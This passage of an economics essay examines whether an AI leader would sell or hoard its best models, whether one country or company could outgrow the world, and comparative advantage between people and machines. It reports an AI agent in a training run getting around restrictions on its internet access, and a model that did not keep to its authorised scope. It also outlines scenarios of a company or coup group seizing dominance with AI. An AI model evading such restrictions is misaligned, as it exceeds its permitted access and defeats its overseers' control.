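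Delays in getting new chips also make selling less attractive. A lab whose research was speeding itself up would value an hour of computing now more than an hour next year. If the chips it bought with the proceeds of a sale took a year to arrive, it might refuse a sale that would otherwise look profitable. So a leader could sell a lot early on to pay for more chips, then move those chips to its own work once an explosion was under way.

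Investors can fill part of the gap, since they might finance a lab that sells very little if they expect it to become enormously valuable later. UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, planned to raise venture capital on these terms and perhaps sell some minor patents. But most investors like to see some evidence before investing billions, and paying customers are good evidence.

A leader is likely to compromise by selling its second-best system and keeping the best for itself. Suppose its rivals can do a job for £10, the leader's older AI can do it for £6, and its newest can do it for £1. If the leader charges £9 to win the customer, it earns £3 a job with the older system and £8 with the newest. Keeping the newest system in house therefore costs it £5 a job, and it might gladly accept that loss to stop rivals from studying the system or customers from using it to compete. If it also feared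 that someone would use the technology to catch up or to break its power, it might not sell the best system at any price.

The older system stays profitable only while rivals are far behind. If one of them learns to do the job for £5, the leader can't match that price with a system that costs £6 to run, so it has to sell something better or lose the income. Withholding better systems also does less to hold rivals back once they have something similar. Competition therefore pushes a lab with a narrow lead to sell nearly everything it has, but the lab can hold back more as its lead grows. In an accelerating explosion the lead grows by itself, so the pressure to sell fades as the technology becomes most valuable.

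The form of the sale also matters. Hanson observed that where patents and copyright protect inventors poorly, producers may prefer to sell parts and keep the recipe for making them. AI companies do much the same when they run a model on their own computers and sell customers its output. The company keeps the file that would let someone else run the model, and it can later raise the price or cut off access, which it couldn't do if it had sold the model outright.

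Fear can prevent sharing even among groups that would all gain from it. Yudkowsky imagined teams that publish every improvement to their artificial researchers. Each team would have to trust that no other was holding back a trick that made its own researchers ten times faster. Hanson thought such fears could be self-fulfilling. In *Total Tech Wars*, another essay in the debate, he warned that a powerful group that believes it is in a total war may refuse to share anything with its opponents, who may then be forced to do the same. He hoped firms would instead let themselves become dependent on one another, each expecting the others to do likewise.

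### What AI companies withheld in 2026

AI companies have started to hold back some of what their best models can do. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and said that paying ChatGPT users and business customers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would give the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own safety rules.

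Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Governments can also block foreign customers' access, even when the leader is a private firm that wants to sell to them. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release because of the hacking abilities of such models.

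These cases fit the second-best pattern only loosely. The company or the government gave safety or security as the reason, not commercial advantage. OpenAI also gave up some of the benefit itself. The Press Trust of India reported in September that the company was pausing training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. A firm that wanted to keep its best system for its own research would be unlikely to do that. Still, customers who can't use a model are in much the same position whatever the reason, and a leader that wanted to hoard its technology could give the same explanation.

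The largest AI companies still depend heavily on money from customers and investors. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. In September it cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that stopped selling would lose its sales revenue at once and might find it much harder to raise investment.

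Competition also limits how much they can withhold. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a leader can't charge much for abilities that these models already offer. In September 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said its best open-weight model scored 46 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE. Claude Opus 5.5, the top model on the index that month, scored 58. Those scores don't show how many months the open models are behind, and they don't cover systems that companies haven't released, so a leader with a large secret lead might look ordinary on the index.

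Money matters to these companies because other people own the things they want to buy. If a leader began making its own chips, electricity and machines, another billion dollars of revenue would be worth less to it, and so would the customers who provided it. The rest of society might then lose its best supplier of AI and its largest buyer at about the same time.

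## Whether a country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A leader that no longer needed customers would still have a much smaller economy than the rest of the world combined. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, and any AI company produces far less. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing faster, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He set aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and called his conclusions tentative.

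### Why a larger economy might grow faster

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy, for example, is about eight times as large as the British one and would remain eight times as large.

Davidson expects a different pattern once machines can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. He thinks this loop, added to the existing ones, would make the growth rate itself keep rising, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. He illustrates the idea with the equation

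Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. The table shows two economies that don't trade with or copy each other, with k chosen so that the larger one starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller one at 1.5%.

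| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

A few months later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real path. But the gap widens well before then. The smaller economy follows the same path 33 years behind, and this delay matters more as growth speeds up, just as a six-month delay did for two AI labs. Davidson reckons that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one economy to end up with nearly everything. A country 14 years behind would then be seven doublings behind, so the leader's output would be 128 times as large.

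The growth rate need not be exactly proportional to the size of the economy, Y. A more general equation sets the growth rate at s·Y^B, where s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows Davidson's equation. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the essay tests and rejects B = 1, but that growth still accelerates whenever B is above 0. With B at 0.5, an economy twice as large would grow only 41% faster, so outgrowing the rest of the world would take much longer.

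### Why the leader needs half of world output

Davidson then considers objections to his own argument, starting with trade. If Britain and the United States trade freely, the size of their combined economy determines how fast they grow. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading with other countries, a trading bloc with the other 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

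Its lead in AI might allow the United States to outproduce the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. This is a loose comparison, since Britain took four centuries, started from a tiny share and never came close to half.

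Davidson doubts that a country could get past half of world output just by bargaining well. If a country with 25% stopped trading, its share would shrink towards zero, so it couldn't demand much. A country with more than half could stop trading and still outgrow the others, so it could insist on terms that preserved its lead.

A group of allies could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, so on these rounded numbers the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia, with the smallest share, left.

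The 50% threshold also depends on everyone having the same technology. In Davidson's example, the whole world gets advanced AI at the same moment. If the leader alone had it, its k would be higher, and with a large enough technological lead it could outgrow the rest of the world from well below half of world output. For example, a country with a quarter of world output would grow faster than the other three-quarters combined if its k were more than three times theirs.

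### The cost of cutting off suppliers

No country is self-sufficient. Davidson grants that a sudden break with foreign suppliers such as ASML would be expensive, but suggests it might cut every country's output to a third and still leave the United States with more than half of the total. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

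Faster growth makes such a loss easier to bear. Recovering from a fall to one-third takes about 1.6 doublings, which would take nearly 50 years at today's pace, 19 months if output doubled every year, and 11 days if it doubled every week.

But Davidson's example assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output, and a break in trade cuts its production to a third of its earlier level. The other countries keep most of the chip factories, so their production falls only to half. Each side then produces 20% of the original world total, and the United States no longer has a majority. A leader would have to replace its most important suppliers before it could rely on being able to stop trading with the rest of the world.

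### Copying and foreign production

Davidson is least certain about technological diffusion, the spread of technology through sales, copying, leaks and spying. Those behind the leader can study what it has already made instead of having to discover each new technology themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped competitors, because it showed that the model did better when it used more computing on each question. Customers can train their own systems on a model's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

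When a company in the leading country sells a new machine abroad, it collects the revenue, but the whole country loses some of its lead. Competing companies would therefore sell far more than a government that wanted to outgrow the world would like. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at first. Davidson also thinks many Americans would dislike impoverishing fellow democracies in order to dominate them.

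Much of the new production might happen outside the leader's country. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would want to sell their services to the people who own or run those factories. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. Even if an American company owned them, their output would count as German, and the German government could tax it. If several AI companies competed to help, the German firms might keep most of the gains, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains.

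Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a group of allies led by the United States, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in a coup might also make the effort, using obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales.

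### The danger of setting a precedent

People might refuse to join a bloc that aims to outgrow the rest of the world if they foresaw that a smaller group within it could later outgrow them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

He doesn't think this fear would always be enough. The members might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a common ideology could hold the bloc together, or that a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away. But the fear would be reasonable for a bloc of allies with barely half of world output, because its smaller members could easily be left behind next.

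### Claims on space

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so Davidson argues that a country able to collect the rest could increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. He isn't sure that a leader could claim a larger share of these resources than its share of the world economy. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if others realised that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. It could get more if arriving first gave it a large advantage.

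Even dividing space in proportion to the size of each economy could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose two economies double every year and the follower is three years behind, so the leader is eight times as large. If each stops growing when it reaches the limits of what the Earth can supply, the follower catches up three years after the leader stops. If they divide space while the ratio is still 8:1, the leader gets 89% of it and the follower may never catch up.

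### A single company

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals. AI would soon do far more thinking than people, so the company would then control nearly all the useful mental work in the world.

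A country or company with the most advanced AI would still need factories, robots and power stations to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year couldn't buy most of it. The company would have to build machines that built more machines before a rival matched its AI.

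In his example, the company buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine more months before it loses its lead. If the capital doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2^9, or 512, to $512 trillion, which exceeds the $400 trillion elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
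| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI could do all human work, and said he would bet against monthly doubling. Binder's calculations from industry tables also gave a doubling time of a year or somewhat longer. At that pace, the company would own less than half a percent of the world's capital when its lead ended.

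In a later note, Davidson wrote that the comparison between the company and others should start at the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much more capable. He thinks this makes the scenario more plausible. But the outcome also depends on the company's starting capital and the length of its lead. If it began with $250 billion and had only a six-month lead, doubling its capital every month would give it $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days.

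Everyone else would also be building. If the other $400 trillion doubled in a year, it would reach about $673 trillion after nine months, still ahead of the company's $512 trillion. The company would pass it less than three weeks later, so the delay would matter only if the company's lead were about to end. But a dollar's worth of new robots might contribute more to growth than a dollar's worth of old buildings, so the company could outgrow the rest of the world before it owned half of the total.

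A company would find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, because a single management team decides what to sell. But its government would have a strong reason to intervene, since the company's factories could also make weapons.

### RAND's two-bloc model

Sytsma's growth model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they use AI (Δz), and in chips, data centres and other hardware (Δh). In some versions he also tracks a gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. When neither bloc is short of hardware, and once the initial head start has faded, the first two gaps change at these yearly rates:

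change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz

change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Here λ and β have different meanings than in the equation for AI research. λx measures how the size of the technology gap affects the gap's growth. If λx is −0.14, copying and other forms of catch-up halve the gap in about five years. If λx is above 0, the gap widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

The leader can also pull ahead without an explosion, because wide use improves AI (β) and better AI is used more widely (ρ). The follower copies the leader's technology and adopts more AI of its own, which makes λx and λz negative. The gaps in technology and use still grow if βρ > λx·λz, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, both gaps are 1, and β and ρ are 0.3, each gap gains 0.3 and loses 0.2 a year, so it grows. If β and ρ are 0.1 instead, each gap shrinks.

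A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But it can spend its higher income on more hardware. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and invested a tenth of it in hardware, its hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire income.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and other values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial lead died away in about 20% of the runs. The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on how quickly investment responded to better technology.

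| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The share of runs that converged hardly varied with the length of the head start, so a longer head start mostly widened gaps that were already growing. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold by year 20. The leader's income in those runs was only about 30% higher on average, which would hardly count as dominance.

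Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had λx above 0. These explosion cases took about ten years on average to reach it. Of the remaining runs, which took longer, 80 got there mainly by reinvesting income in hardware and only two through the flywheel alone.

Starting from equality, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. By comparison, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the whole world. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) had already estimated an advantage of at least 25 points by 2045 for economies where AI agents make up 90% or more of the research workforce. That agrees with the later model, but it is weak support because both come from the same researcher.

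Sytsma also simulated what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and investment. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the explosion cases and 92.8% of the others. A milder policy of keeping the leader's products out of other countries prevented it in at most 0.8% of the explosion cases and at most 19.3% of the others.

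### How far to trust the simulations

These percentages are not probabilities, because 62.5% of Sytsma's draws assumed an explosion from the outset. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above 0 produces an explosion. He based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. He assumed that software was doubling every six months and that automation would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's gain in speed survives copying. He had some evidence for the half, but chose the quarter for simplicity. Together these assumptions give 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50.

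The model also uses 0.53 as the rate at which Δx multiplies, when it is actually the amount that such a speed-up would add to Δx each year. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. As Δx rises beyond 1, the leader's advantage in speed grows without limit in the model. Sytsma acknowledges that constant values and simple linear equations are only approximations, and that catch-up might get stronger as the gap widens.

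Readers can adjust the results for how likely they think an explosion is. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had λx above 0, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others (about 5%) did. Someone who gave an explosion a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%.

Late denial also did poorly partly because of how Sytsma defined it. His strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06. If the values above 0 are spread evenly up to 0.5, that would bring just 12% of them to 0 or below, close to the 11.5% success rate. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the policy changes other values too. A follower that could interfere more with the leader's research might do much better. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs. Any follower would also need some control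 over the leader's supplies to be able to deny them.

The model includes almost no trade. In an appendix on its limitations, Sytsma explains that the two blocs are separate economies whose only explicit links are flows of capital. He notes that if the leader exported AI-intensive products, both blocs might benefit, and the follower might have less reason to develop its own. The model therefore can't test Davidson's point that trading partners grow together. It also doesn't show that the follower becomes poor. If both blocs started with equal incomes, a hundredfold gap could open because the leader's income rose 200-fold while the follower's doubled.

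### The history of catch-up growth

Countries that led in technology have generally lost their lead, as Sytsma notes of Britain in machinery and America in semiconductors. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. Sytsma based the negative end of his range for λx partly on studies of how quickly research results lose their value, a rate often assumed to be 15% a year. He found no historical precedent for the positive end.

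Countries that fall behind do not automatically catch up, though. Output per person in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that newer technologies reached poor countries sooner, but that the gap in how intensively countries used them had widened. Sytsma warns that a country can match the leader's best AI models without matching its income, because it may lack the hardware or the businesses to use them widely.

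Copying is also limited, because it can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind gains from both its own research and the leader's discoveries. If it catches up, it can advance only through its own research.

All of this happened while leaders and followers both relied on human researchers. Suppose foreign engineers need a year to take apart a new machine and learn to make it. If the leader's technology doubles in quality every ten years, their copy will be only about 7% worse than the latest version when they finish. If it doubles every month, the latest version will be 4,096 times better than their copy. Followers with good AI could copy faster, but if progress were that rapid, an AI six months behind might be far too weak to help.

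A follower would have another chance to catch up if the software explosion ran into its limits, because the follower's AI could then become almost as good as the leader's. Its chances would depend on how much the leader had built in the meantime. Over a six-month lead, the leader's stock of factories would grow by 41% if it doubled every year, or 64-fold if it doubled every month.

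## What each side gains from trade when one is far more productive

Even a leader with far more machines than everyone else combined can sometimes gain by buying from people, because its opportunity costs differ from theirs. The economist David Ricardo set out this principle of comparative advantage in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master could wind bobbins faster than the apprentice but leaves the job to him, because winding would take time away from weaving.

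### A worked example

Suppose one of the leader's machines can write 1,000 units of software or provide 100 units of care for the sick and elderly in an hour, while a person can produce one unit of either. The leader gives up 10 units of software for each unit of care its machine provides, but a person gives up only one. People are a thousand times less productive than the machine at writing software but only a hundred times less productive at providing care, so their comparative advantage is in care.

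Both sides gain if a unit of care sells for between 1 and 10 units of software. At a price of 5, a person can buy 5 units of software with an hour of caring, instead of producing one unit with an hour of programming. The leader gives up 5 units of software for each unit of care, instead of the 10 it would forgo by providing the care itself. The last two columns of the table show the leader's gain as a share of its output, depending on how many hours its machines run for each hour that people work.

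| Price of a unit of care | What a person's hour buys | Leader's saving per unit | Gain with 1 machine-hour per person-hour | Gain with 1,000 machine-hours per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 software | 1 software | 9 software | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 2 software | 2 software | 8 software | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 5 software | 5 software | 5 software | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 10 software | 10 software | 0 | 0 | 0 |

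At the highest price, the person's income is ten times what it would be without trade. The leader never gains more than 0.9%, and its gain shrinks as it builds more machines. The tenfold figure applies only to someone who wants nothing but software, because an hour of caring still provides one unit of care. A person who spent half of each hour's earnings on care would have 5 units of software and half a unit of care, compared with half a unit of each without trade.

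*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* measures a similar trade in energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, each side uses half the energy it would have needed to make what it receives, but the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves only 10.

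Trade also requires the more productive side to want what people are selling. A company's owners and customers might well want care, but an AI system with its own aims might have no use for it at any price. People would then have to find something else to offer.

### How the two sides share the gain

The price of care depends on how much the machines' owners want and how much people offer. Suppose the owners want 5,000 units a day. If people offer only 2,000, machines have to provide the other 3,000, giving up 10 units of software for each, and competing owners will bid the price of human care up to 10 units of software. If people offer 8,000, carers will undercut one another until the price is close to 1, where they would do just as well writing software themselves.

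In *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy where computing keeps getting more abundant, Pascual Restrepo (2025) expects something like the high price for any work that the economy can't grow without. The amount of human work stays fixed while everything else expands, so machines end up doing some of each kind of essential work, and their costs set the price. In the example, a carer then earns 10 units of software an hour, which a machine writes in 36 seconds.

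Restrepo makes an exception for work that the economy can grow without, which he thinks might include crafts and hospitality. Some of this work may be done entirely by people, but only because so many are available that it isn't worth using a machine. Like the carers who offered 8,000 units, they earn less than the machine would cost.

People therefore get the best price when they supply only a small part of what the leader uses. But Restrepo assumes a competitive market. A leader with no rivals could offer just 1.1 units of software for an hour of care, since the carers' only alternative would be to work for themselves or one another. People would get close to the tenfold gain only if several owners of similar machines competed for their work.

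*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from a model of trade among people and AI agents. When some agents are much more powerful than others, the weaker agents don't buy the powerful agents' products in equilibrium, so they get no benefit from them. In examples like Ricardo's, the weaker side usually has the most to gain. The contrast suggests that whether trade will help people depends on how the market works as well as on the difference in ability.

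### When arranging the work costs too much

A machine can provide a unit of care in 36 seconds. The leader gains from hiring a person instead only if finding someone, explaining the job and checking the result take less than 32.4 seconds of machine time for each hour of human work. The other 3.6 seconds are needed to write one unit of software, the least the carer will accept as pay. If the arrangements take 20 seconds, the leader can pay at most 4.4 units of software instead of 10.

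*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms made up of people and AI, includes a similar condition. People who are worse than AI at their jobs can still be worth hiring if their wages reflect both their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing. Those wages also have to match what the workers could get elsewhere.

Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, doubts that most jobs would pass this test. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he argues that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person.

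This problem gets worse as machines get faster. If the leader's machines became ten times as productive at both jobs, the leader would still give up 10 units of software for each unit of care, and any price between 1 and 10 would still benefit both sides. But a machine could now do a person's hour of care in 3.6 seconds, so the trade wouldn't be worthwhile if arranging it took four seconds. The leader's AI would probably get faster at giving instructions and checking work too, but people would read and reply no faster than before, which matters if the machines can't do other work while they wait.

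The machine time spent arranging work matters less for long jobs. If the leader spends ten minutes of machine time hiring and training a carer who then works for 2,000 hours, that comes to only 0.3 seconds per hour worked. Steady work is therefore more likely to survive than errands and other short tasks.

People may also lose work that consists of many linked steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how to divide a job between people and AI. In this model, the cheapest plan can give AI a step in which people have the comparative advantage, however large that advantage is, because letting AI run through several neighbouring steps together can be cheaper. Suppose AI does the first and last steps of a job, and the middle step would cost as much as 8 seconds of machine time if AI did it, or 5 if a person did. If handing the work over and checking it adds the equivalent of another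 4 seconds, using a person costs 9 in total, so leaving the whole job to AI is cheaper.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with us sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks the usual explanation for this, that ants have nothing to offer and we could take it if they did, is mistaken. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, mend cracks, chase away other insects and spy on people. We can't get these services by force. At most, we could kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

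Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and that $5 might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in America charge around $35 an hour, so people would happily pay enough for the ants to live well.

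She concludes that the real obstacle is communication. People have no way to explain a job to ants or offer them a wage, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If ants could understand even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would be better off. An AI could easily explain such an offer to people.

Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. She wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with us. In the worked example, arranging a trade with ants would cost far too much, however useful their work was. Dealing with people would cost much less, but the leader would also save very little by employing them.

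### Noah Smith's argument about scarce computing

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known case that people could still have plenty of well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every job. He argues that AI needs computing power, while human brains and muscles don't. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will save it for the most valuable jobs.

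Suppose an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. The computing needed to run the AI doctor for that hour could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would waste $1,000, so the human doctor gets the job despite being only a fifth as good. Smith adds that a very rich society might pay people more and more for such work. If average income reached $10 million a year, the rich wouldn't hesitate to spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

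Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later and stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires a limit that applies to the amount of AI but not to people. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too, and he warned that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food.

Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would undermine his argument. He reasons that more AI makes society richer, that a richer society wants more from AI, and that the opportunity cost of using AI for a minor job therefore keeps rising. The last step doesn't follow, because the opportunity cost depends on what the next hour of computing could earn, and that can fall even as total output grows.

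In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Newman asked why computing would stay scarce. He imagined a ruler who cared only about material wealth and could either support human workers or spend the same resources on more chip factories. Newman expected the factories to be the better investment.

Suppose an hour of computing in Smith's example costs only $50 to supply. Competing companies will keep adding more computing until the next hour is worth about $50, because until then they can profit. An AI appointment will then cost $50. If the human doctor is as good as the AI but takes five times as long, the doctor can charge at most $10 an hour.

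Smith had suggested that computing might remain scarce even with plenty of energy, citing Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Newman replied that the world economy could still afford new factories, and that if the latest kind ever became too expensive, companies could build more of the previous kind. Smith agreed.

By the end, Smith and Newman largely agreed on what would follow. If something naturally limits the amount of AI, there should be plenty of work for people, though Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit. Without one, governments could create a limit, for example by restricting electricity for data centres. They could also share out the wealth, perhaps by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. If they did neither, much of the population could become very poor. Both thought this quite avoidable,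 and Smith added that such poverty could happen only if AI replaced every human skill.

Smith's argument is more convincing for the first few years. The industry can't increase the supply of advanced chips quickly, as ASML's backlog of orders shows, so a leader might pay well for human work that freed some of its chips for other uses. Better software would ease the shortage by getting more work out of each chip. Once the leader could also build chip factories quickly, computing would stay scarce only if there were a political limit that the leader couldn't or wouldn't get around.

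### Slow work and bad work

The doctor example also treats quality as if it were speed. If human doctors were only slower, five hours of their time could replace one hour of AI. But if their appointments are worth less because they miss more illnesses, five of them can't replace one AI appointment. A patient who pays $50 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 is $950 better off, so she would choose it over a human appointment worth $200 even if the human one were free. But at Smith's price of $2,000, nobody would book the AI, and the human doctor would still have patients.

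Newman's examples are surgery and driving. Few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate than AI, and few companies would let a person drive a delivery van if AI were much safer. He adds that people may waste valuable materials that AI would use better. A slow tailor can sell coats cheaply, but one who ruins expensive cloth may not be worth employing even without pay.

People are more likely to keep jobs where mistakes do little harm or where customers specifically want a person. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that top chess players still have jobs, although chess programs are far better and cost much less to run.

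### Whether the pay is enough to live on

Comparative advantage means that some trade can benefit both sides, but the pay may still be less than a person needs to live on. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their owners sent them to slaughter once cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about Ricardo's law of comparative advantage.

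A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that if AI could do all human work with fewer physical resources, giving those resources to AI would make more sense than using them to keep people alive. People might then have a comparative advantage only in theory.

In the worked example, people can refuse a bad offer and make a unit of software or care for themselves, so trade on terms they accept can't leave them with less than that. But this protection depends on the leader respecting their refusal, and on their still having the land and energy they need to produce anything. The leader might outbid them for both. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, a superintelligence can steal what people have made if it gains more that way than by trading.

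Trade can also make people richer on average while making some of them poorer. Suppose half of a population can only write software and the other half can only provide care. Before the leader arrives, they exchange one unit of software for one of care. The leader then offers five units of software for one of care. Carers can now buy five times as much software with an hour's work, but programmers can buy only a fifth as much care and can't retrain.

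The carers could compensate the programmers and still come out ahead. Paul Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, objected to economists who treat this possibility as an answer to the losers when there is no evidence that anyone has compensated them or will. Wages can also fall while everyone keeps working. In *Organizing Intelligence*, even a minimal form of human-level AI can have this effect, because it increases output and lowers the price of that output.

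### When the leader gets better at what people sell

The most that people can earn from trade depends on how productive the leader is at one job relative to the other. If its machines improve equally at both jobs, that limit doesn't change. If they improve at only one, people could gain or lose a great deal.

| What a machine-hour makes | What care costs the leader | What people sell | The most a person's hour can buy |
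|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 software or 100 care | 10 software | Care | 10 software |
| 100,000 software or 100 care | 1,000 software | Care | 1,000 software |
| 1,000 software or 1,000 care | 1 software | Nothing | 1 software or 1 care |
| 1,000 software or 10,000 care | 0.1 software | Software | 10 care |

When the leader becomes a hundred times better at writing software, people can benefit because the software they buy gets cheaper. If it instead becomes ten times better at caring, neither side has a reason to trade, and a carer who was earning 10 units of software goes back to earning one. If its caring improves another tenfold, trade resumes in the other direction, with people writing software and buying care.

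Samuelson used the same reasoning in 2004 to dispute the claim that free trade always makes up for the harm done by foreign competition. In his example, the United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. People spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income as the square root of the amount of good 1 it consumes multiplied by the amount of good 2. Dividing by the number of workers gives these figures:

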